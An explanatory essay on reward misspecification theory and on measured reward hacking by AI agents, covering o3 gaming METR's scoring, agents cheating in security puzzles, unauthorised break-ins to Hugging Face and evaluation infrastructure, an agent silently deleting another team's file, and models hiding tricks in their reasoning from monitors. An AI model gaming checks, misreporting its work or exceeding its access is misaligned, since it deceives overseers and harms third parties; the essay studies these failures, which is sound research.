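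Their main theorem concerns how much utility can be lost. It uses a compactness condition, which requires that for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for any u, any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, and any omitted attribute, there is some value B such that optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower if that attribute's minimum is below B. The loss can therefore be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever optimisation method the robot uses.

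Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't by itself determine whether optimising the proxy leaves people worse off. It is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a floor, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

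Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the proxy all the way must leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds starting from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). It also holds for the electricity company if, as seems likely, the company prefers its present grid to any grid with no protective shutdowns, however few outages that grid records. But the result is about the long run, and like the original theorem it doesn't establish how much optimisation is too much.

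Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, in which case a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. Or people could keep replacing the proxy with one that includes the attributes that matter most at that point, and stop the robot before it moves too far. The second remedy works if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with the updates, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state.

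Neth replies that both remedies require people to track attributes they used a proxy to avoid measuring. A more modest policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. People can do this without measuring every attribute, but they still have to notice the decline, and the harm may come long after its cause. The robot needs no model of intent under any of these remedies, because people's understanding of what they want makes up for what the proxy omits. People have less time to apply that understanding when the robot is faster and more capable.

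### How much designers would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues, whose power-grid example appears throughout this discussion, measure the problem in bits. They ask how much information about the designers' wishes a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is going to maximise it. Their model works as follows:

1. A policy π leads to an outcome o with probability ρ\*(o | π). The designers value that outcome at r\*(o), which is between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.
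2. The designers give the agent a proxy r̂ before it learns about its environment ρ\*.
3. The agent learns ρ\* perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. V̂ is the expected true reward of that policy.

The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designers convey their wishes in a fixed-length message, it must contain at least that many bits.

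Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes. With an untrained network as its policy, a humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. For the electricity company, V₀ is the value of the grid as people run it today. The primordial value V̄ is what a capable agent achieves by maximising the best reward function that anyone could choose without such information. This agent can rearrange the world to suit an essentially arbitrary target, so Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be near zero and far below V₀.

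They then choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under that arbitrary target. They call expected performance below V† catastrophic. V† can be as high as V₀, so "catastrophic" can include results only slightly worse than leaving things alone.

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of what the agent can bring about. If V̂ is at least V†, then

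I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a comparison value V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01, D is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives the minimum amount of information:

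| Highest attainability | Minimum information in the proxy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.33 bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits, about 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits, about 290 gigabytes |

A simplified version of the proof shows why the requirement multiplies. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, and the designers want at least an even chance of a safe one. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designers don't know which group that will be, so they need a proxy that ranks a safe outcome highest in about half of the groups. Raising the chance from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or at least 2.33 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists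 alternatives in case the preferred outcome is out of reach.

The result depends heavily on p. A digital photograph can exceed 290 kilobytes, so with these values an attainability of one in a million would not be much of an obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. An outcome in their model is a complete record of what the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and they suggest that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records. But with a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if the comparison value is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That could be right if nearly all possible records are worthless gibberish, but it is less obviously right if we count only outcomes that differ in ways people care about.

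The bound also doesn't grow with every kind of capability. An agent that could bring about any outcome in any environment would have an attainability of 1, and its designers might only need to identify one safe outcome. The difficulty arises when the agent knows exactly which outcomes are possible but its designers had to write the proxy without knowing.

### Testing the assumptions

The hardest assumption to accept is that rewards are independent, so that learning how much the company would hate a blackout on Monday tells us nothing about how much it would hate one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which outcomes form known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster share the same reward, rewards are independent between clusters, and p becomes the highest attainability of any cluster.

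They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a cluster are always attainable or unattainable together, reaching the cluster is no easier than reaching one of its members. This is reasonable for nearly identical outcomes, but a broad cluster, such as "the power stays on and the safeguards still work", contains outcomes that suit very different circumstances. If the agent could reliably reach this cluster in half of all environments, and the other values stayed the same, the bound would be only about 4.7 bits.

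A model of intent could greatly reduce how much the engineers have to specify. A system that understands why the company counts outages can group outcomes by what the engineers care about, so they don't have to describe each one. This helps only if the grouping shapes the system's objective. If the system still maximises the count, understanding the groups doesn't change what it pursues.

The theorem also requires a fixed proxy. It covers a score that the company patched repeatedly during testing, but not one it keeps patching while the agent works. It also doesn't cover agents that keep learning what people want, as in an assistance game, or objectives that judge actions directly, as imitation does. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often train a system, stop early and then deploy it without further learning. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising a reward when people use it,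 though it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would be safe.

### "Goldilocks' Law"

The same paper has a more hopeful theorem about limited agents. Let P₀ choose evenly among the policies that look best to someone with no information about the particular environment or the designers' wishes. A limited agent chooses a distribution over policies, P, that maximises

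λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

This is the objective under a KL penalty, with the optimisation pressure λ in place of 1/β. Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some of the policies in P₀ may turn out better than others. Then for any positive limit K on the information in the proxy, some proxy within the limit and some λ > 0 give the agent an expected true reward above V₀.

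A little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of pressure exist, but the company can't use it to determine whether its outage count is suitable or to find λ.

Their practical proposals follow from the two results. Developers can limit a system's capability by keeping it close to a base policy or stopping its training early, though this gives up some of the value it could have produced. They can also keep it learning what people want. It could learn from people's corrections as they watch it work, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from evidence of their wishes in its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues consider continued learning promising but have not shown when it would prevent catastrophe.

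### Whether a disastrous proxy is likely

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who check that an agent's values are close to human values before releasing it. In the paper's railway example, two trains approach a junction and the agent controls two switches. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and the trains crash if both turn.

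| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states but prefers the fourth, the crash, to the others. Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic if optimising it without limit reduces expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and optimisation method. They prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates even one wrong state, provided people consider no state perfect and are not indifferent between all states. A junction with 20 switches has about a million states, so a safe test could not allow an error rate of even one in a million.

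The danger may not show at moderate power. Suppose the starting chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, the other three states are equally likely, and the agent follows the best policy under a KL penalty, where k is the optimisation pressure.

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
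| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

Someone who tested the agent only up to a power of 20 would see steady improvement.

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. In a version with continuous states, they construct one by adding a narrow spike to the human value function at its worst point. The spike can be thin enough for the proxy to pass any test that tolerates some error, but they admit that training wouldn't naturally produce such a function. Estimating how likely such proxies are would require a probability distribution over the values that training might create. Training probably favours simple functions, but nobody has described this bias precisely enough to make that estimate.

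An error that would make the agent at the junction prefer the crash can exist but be unlikely to occur. In a rough calculation, if the agent is wrong about one randomly chosen state and gives it a random value between 0 and 1, the chance that it prefers the crash is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 percent. Real errors aren't random, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An agent that considers more options is also more likely to find a mistake, as with the flawed approval model.

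Cross and colleagues also consider agents that value everything people value but weight those things differently, a case Neth had noted is missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, yet do best by its own standard when it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. Even if it increases both until it can improve one only by reducing the other, it can still end up with the trade-off that is worst for people. A complete list of what matters is therefore not enough if the system gets the weights badly wrong.

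### Which restraints survive

These results use several measures of capability, including the range of available policies, knowledge of the environment and the strength of the search. When choosing a restraint, it is more useful to know what a system can do about a particular loophole. The grid agent might be unable to find a way to loosen the thresholds, or it might find one by trial and error without knowing that anyone would object. It might know that the company would strongly object and be able to loosen them anyway. Or it might be able to change the outage records, or the opinions of the engineers who judge its work.

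Once a system can change the measurement, rewarding it for good behaviour can backfire. If engineers press a button whenever the agent does well, an agent that maximises button presses does best by taking control of the button. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative due to Daniel Dewey, in which the agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its present objective. A plan to tamper with that objective will usually score poorly. This removes the reason to seize the button, but the present objective still has to be right. If the objective is to give people what they want, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want something easier to provide.

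A limit on optimisation can also fail at this stage if the system can remove it. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantiliser has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself, or to make the agents it builds quantilisers.

The levels in the table need not arrive neatly in order, and one system can be at different levels for different loopholes.

| What the system can do | Restraints that can still work | What they assume |
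| --- | --- | --- |
| It cannot find the loophole | Ordinary testing and patching of the proxy | The system does not suddenly improve, and its designers do not mistake its limits for proof that the proxy is sound |
| It finds the loophole without understanding that people would object | Patching; quantilisers, KL penalties and early stopping; side-effect penalties; approval of single steps; keeping the system ignorant of people | People notice failures before the harm is permanent; the loophole is rare in the base distribution; designers set the limits well; overseers recognise a bad step; the task does not require a model of people |
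| It understands that people would object and can exploit the loophole anyway | Making intent the target; limits on optimisation; approval of single steps | Intent governs the system, which stays uncertain enough to ask; the limits cover whole plans as well as single choices; overseers can still judge each step |
| It can affect the measurement or the judges | Limits outside its control; scoring plans by its present objective; automatic checks that persuasion cannot influence, such as proof checkers | The system cannot get round the limits or build a successor without them; its present objective is sound and gives it no reason to change people; the task has a reliable automatic check |

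## What AI agents do when they know what was meant

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, language models usually know what their users mean, so they can reach the level in the capability table where a system exploits a loophole while knowing that people would object. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's knowledge of intent guides its actions by asking it what the user wanted and comparing its answer with what it does. A stronger test is to change what the model believes people want, keep the scoring the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

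### METR's tests of o3

The clearest early case is o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how o3 behaved on automatically scored programming and AI research tasks. One task asked for very fast code to do a calculation. o3 wrote code that looked up and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated.

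METR found gaming in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, was more than 43 times as high, or about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the score in every run. Gaming may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them. Because the rate differs so much between the two sets of tasks, a model's tendency to game can't be summarised in a single percentage.

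These tests gave o3 no reward for a high score. METR therefore treats the gaming as a habit that o3 learned in training, where tricks that raised the score would have earned reward.

METR also asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention. For the plan to look up the answer, o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so part of its gaming may have come from misunderstanding. o3 gave the 10 noes after the fact, so they don't show that it considered the user's wishes while working. But its reasoning shows that it planned some exploits deliberately. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over a sample of 2,752 earlier queries and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases, where METR confirmed that o3 had reasoned about gaming the score.

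METR then tried stating the intent in the prompt. It asked o3 to speed up a script that trains a language model, added one of four instructions, and ran each version 20 times, counting how often o3's first response contained a plan to game the score. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and most runs still contained such a plan. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to game the score in 14 of the 20 runs.

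The instructions made the user's intent explicit but did not change the scoring. If the user's intent had determined how o3 behaved on this task, the instructions should have changed its behaviour a great deal.

### Whether o3 thought it was playing a game

METR considers a more innocent explanation, that o3 may have seen the tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. In that case, the problem was that o3 misunderstood what METR wanted. This explanation is most plausible for security tasks, which ask the model to hack something. It fits less well with the 10 times o3 answered no and with the prompts that told it not to cheat. But METR admits that its story about the scientists was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. The model might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

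*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication done as a one-week course project, gives some further evidence. It reports gaming in all 10 runs of the same task. Neither adding a sentence that ruled out the obvious shortcut nor rewriting the whole prompt helped. Because o3 kept mentioning a scoreboard, an automatic grader and a simulation, the author tried warning it that any cheating would lead to disqualification. Only 3 of 10 runs then gamed the score. A chatty message that imitated a colleague's request brought the gaming back.

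Earlier prompts had already ruled out the shortcut, so the warning gave o3 no new information about what the user wanted. It added that the shortcut would no longer count as a success. The drop in gaming fits the idea that o3 thought it was playing a game, since games have rules about disqualification. It fits equally well with the idea that o3 does whatever it expects to score well. The samples are small, and another language model classified which runs counted as gaming, but a drop from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

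People who attempted METR's tasks could also have treated them as a game, and METR paid them for high scores, but it knows of only one person who gamed a task the way the models did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and in rare cases they did.

### Whether a model follows its developer or its grader

A model that optimises for its score and one that optimises for what its user wants behave alike whenever the scoring rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes these goals conflict. In one example from the paper, a partly trained model was asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and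 answered 4.

A grader is whatever scores a model's answers, such as a test program or another model. Simply telling a model what its grader likes is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs with further training on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The experiment works like this:

1. The researchers choose two ways of doing the same thing. In the programming language Python, for example, a program can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
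2. They train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
3. They train another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each uses comprehensions.

The "grader gap" is the rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader likes them, minus the rate in the copy whose grader likes loops. Rates of 70 and 20 percent would give a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed its developer and zero for one that ignored both. The developer's opposing preference matters because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too.

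Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. When the researchers set those three against each other, the gaps stayed small. The training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than more obedient to authority in general.

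The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The researchers taught one copy of the model that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. Which of these a copy was taught made little difference with the early version of o3 but a large difference with the late one.

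Two results give good reason to think the method measures what it should. When the researchers trained an open model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the largest gap on short programming tasks always favoured whichever one it had been trained to please. They also tested a copy of the model trained by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to game its scores. The copy's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

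This comes close to the test for the grid agent, in which the engineers change what they want and the score stays the same. As its training progressed, o3 behaved increasingly like an agent that understands the engineers' message and keeps lowering the outage count. But these copies of o3 had no safety training, and users never had access to them. A researcher commenting on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* considers it an open question how far safety training undoes this pull towards reward and how far it only masks it, but thinks the pull is "definitely not completely undone".

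### What reasoning training changes

If training models on scores makes them pursue scores, they should game their tasks more often after that training than before. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends a better email assistant. The paper compares how often the model hides that message with how often it hides a similar one about a replacement for the user's Slack assistant, which is no threat to the model.

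All the leading models tested gamed their tasks at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on problems that reward reasoning. Gaming rose in all four, by between 32 and 170 percent. The smallest rise was in a model that had already learned from the written reasoning of other models before this training. On average, gaming rose by 301 percent in the programming settings, compared with 43 percent elsewhere. Much of the training was on programming, so models may have learned to game similar tasks there.

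Part of the rise reflects ability, because some models couldn't make enough progress on the more complicated tasks to game them before the extra training. But gaming increased in seven of the eight settings, so it must have increased in at least one of the two multiple-choice tests, where gaming means picking the answer that the prompt identifies as high-scoring. Almost any model can do that, so the increase there suggests that the training also made models more inclined to game.

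Letting a model reason for longer has a weaker effect. All six models in this test gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably prevent gaming, even though a model could use it to consider what the user meant.

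Instructions worked better here than they had with o3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, and gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings, where one of the tests the model's code must pass expects a wrong answer. Outside an experiment, designers often couldn't give such specific instructions, because they wouldn't know which exploits to forbid.

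The researchers also gave models the option to decline a task. In a data-entry setting, one task file is empty, and a model can game the check by inventing an answer. When the prompt told models to skip tasks they couldn't solve, the rate of gaming fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. The option helped less in the programming settings. Overall, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but had little effect on gaming by the others or slightly increased it.

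Some gaming happens because a model has no acceptable way to report failure. The model may have a good idea of what the user wants and still invent an answer, then act on what it knows once the prompt allows it to stop.

### Cheating in security tests

Models also game tasks that they could complete honestly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 security puzzles, each of which involved breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. They counted it as cheating if a model looked for a published solution or searched the test's files for the answer. Each model attempted every puzzle with each of three prompts. One didn't mention cheating, another told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the strictest listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

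Models tried to cheat on 33.0 percent of puzzles when the prompt didn't mention cheating. This is weak evidence that they ignored anyone's intent, since nobody had told them not to look things up. The rate fell to 18.6 percent with an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and to 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt. Models honestly solved an average of 26.1 percent of puzzles with no instruction, 36.0 percent with the plain instruction and 34.4 percent with the strictest one, so some had evidently been cheating on puzzles they could solve.

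The plain instruction mostly changes what a model knows about intent, while the threat of failure also changes the score it should expect. Both seem to matter, although the strict prompt's longer list of forbidden actions may account for some of the further drop. In eight cases, seven of them under the strictest prompt, a model mentioned the instruction in its reasoning and then broke it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found both disregard and misunderstanding in its own security tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time. When AISI asked the models afterwards, in less than half of cases they described what they had done as wrong, and AISI thinks some of them may really have believed it was allowed. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Often a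 model's reasoning before it cheated didn't mention cheating.

### Incidents outside the test environment

In 2026, some agents went beyond the systems their evaluators had given them. A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, but the model kept trying and eventually attempted to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

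The most serious incident was in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. The answers would have raised their score without showing whether they had the skills the evaluation was meant to measure. That motive fits a system that pursues its score, but it doesn't show whether the agents considered what their evaluators wanted.

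In September, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in their cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security puzzle with no legitimate solution. It has also renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, but says the most concerning behaviour is still difficult to identify before release.

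These incidents are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is, because people report the worst ones. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that a monitor had found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4 percent) of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude agents doing research.

### Whether stronger models game less

The most recent measurements are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched at the start of December 2026. It tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others InternetUA reported from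 the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available are near the top of the table. This could be because capability reduces gaming, or because of how OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have the seven lowest rates, train them. A few months earlier, METR had found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, according to Forkast. The tests are different, so the two results don't measure an improvement, but they make it hard to believe that gaming simply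 falls as models get better.

Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between capability and cheating across the models they tested. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Pooling models from different developers could still hide a trend within each developer's models. Kouremetis and colleagues tested successive versions from the same company, so their figures allow a rough check. The table gives the share of puzzles on which each model tried to cheat.

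| Model | No instruction | Told to solve it legitimately | Also threatened with failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |

With no instruction, newer versions of Opus cheated more and the newer GPT cheated less, so pooling the results hides a difference between developers. Once the prompt told them to solve the puzzle legitimately, the newer model cheated less in both families. Opus 4.8 cheated on most puzzles with no instruction but on very few with this one, so its choices depended heavily on what the prompt said people wanted. This is only suggestive, because each model attempted just 23 puzzles per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that differences of up to four puzzles, or about 17 points,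 could be chance. The three versions of Opus also passed about the same number of puzzles with no instruction, so the differences between them may be due more to training than to capability.

Low rates of gaming can also come from a lack of capability, but capability evidently doesn't make gaming inevitable. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed models ten programs by an agent that had learned to fool its tests, then gave them a programming task of their own. Most of the open models hardly ever adopted the trick, in some cases perhaps because they couldn't recognise it or make it work. Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 84.9 percent of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent. But the newer Claude Opus 5 used it in only 17.4 percent, and GPT-5.5, which was certainly able to, in 0.4 percent.

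A model that rarely cheats when it works alone may cheat often in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Changing only the cheat's label from accepted to rejected made copying less common, but most agents still copied it. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. A rejected label is fairly good evidence of what people want, so these agents' knowledge of intent had some effect on their behaviour, but often not enough to stop them cheating.

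### Permitted and forbidden exploits in training

Developers want to train models to act on what they know about intent. One group of experiments tests whether a model's understanding of an exploit affects what the model learns from being rewarded for using it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to fool the tests in its programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. As they expected, it learned to use them constantly, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. These included sabotage of safety research, cooperation with hackers and reasoning about harmful goals, according to *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper. Further training on human ratings only partly solved the problem. According to The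 Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that gaming the tests is allowed. The model could still use the same tricks and earn the same reward, but The Decoder reports that it became less misaligned elsewhere. Prompts that strictly banned this made sabotage and lying more likely.

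Forbidding a behaviour might make a model worse if training still rewards that behaviour. Suppose the company trains the grid agent in a simulator that rewards it for loosening thresholds. If the instructions forbid this, the agent earns reward each time it disobeys, and may learn to ignore the company whenever doing so improves its score. If the instructions allow anything in the simulator, the agent can loosen thresholds without disobeying, so the training gives it no reason to become disobedient in general.

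The experiment therefore shows that a model's understanding of intent can affect what it learns, even while it is gaming its score. The exploit and the reward are the same in each case, and only the stated attitude of the people in charge differs. If the model had represented that attitude without using it, as o3 seemed to do on METR's task, the wording should not have changed what it learned.

But this is a weaker role than governing behaviour. Inoculation prompting removes the conflict between the instructions and the reward by changing the instructions, and the model can still game the reward during training. Another, more superficial explanation is that the model learns to treat the permission as a cue and misbehaves less without it. Its behaviour would then still depend on what people had told it, but this might not extend to cases where it had to work out their wishes for itself.

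Hu and colleagues studied whether prohibiting models from gaming tests would prevent it. They trained four small open models on difficult programming problems, using a test program that the models could fool in three known ways. The prompt described all three and framed them in one of five ways, ranging from a request to use them to a prohibition. All four models learned to game the tests. Prohibiting the gaming delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid the trick or presented it as legitimate.

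One of these models could still recognise all the tricks as reward hacking when the researchers asked, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. The training had left its general knowledge intact but changed how it applied that knowledge to itself. A monitor that checked only whether the model knew the rule would have missed the problem.

This was a hard test for a ban because the models hardly ever solved the problems honestly, which left gaming as almost their only way to earn the reward for passing. A ban might work better on tasks that a model can do, as it did for the stronger models in the security puzzles. It might also work better if training rewarded compliance, which Hu and colleagues' test program did not.

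Developers can try to supply that reward by punishing the gaming they detect, but a model can learn from the penalties to hide it. METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find exploits, then fixing the scoring so that they stop working for every model. This helps with loopholes that people can recognise, but it has the same limits as patching any other proxy. Anthropic says that reducing gaming in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

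Another approach is to teach intent before rewarding anything. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes first training models to understand the document that sets out how they should behave, then giving them the usual alignment training. The later training then carried over better to new situations. This suggests that what a model knows about its designers' wishes can shape what it learns from examples of good behaviour, much as permission and prohibition shape what it learns from exploits.

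None of these methods guarantees that a model behaves well for the right reason. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that shares its developers' aims and one that wants a grader's approval can behave identically while a grader is watching. Training against bad behaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent could come from either kind of model. Researchers could test which kind it is by training copies of it to believe that its graders and developers want opposite things, then observing whose wishes the copies follow.
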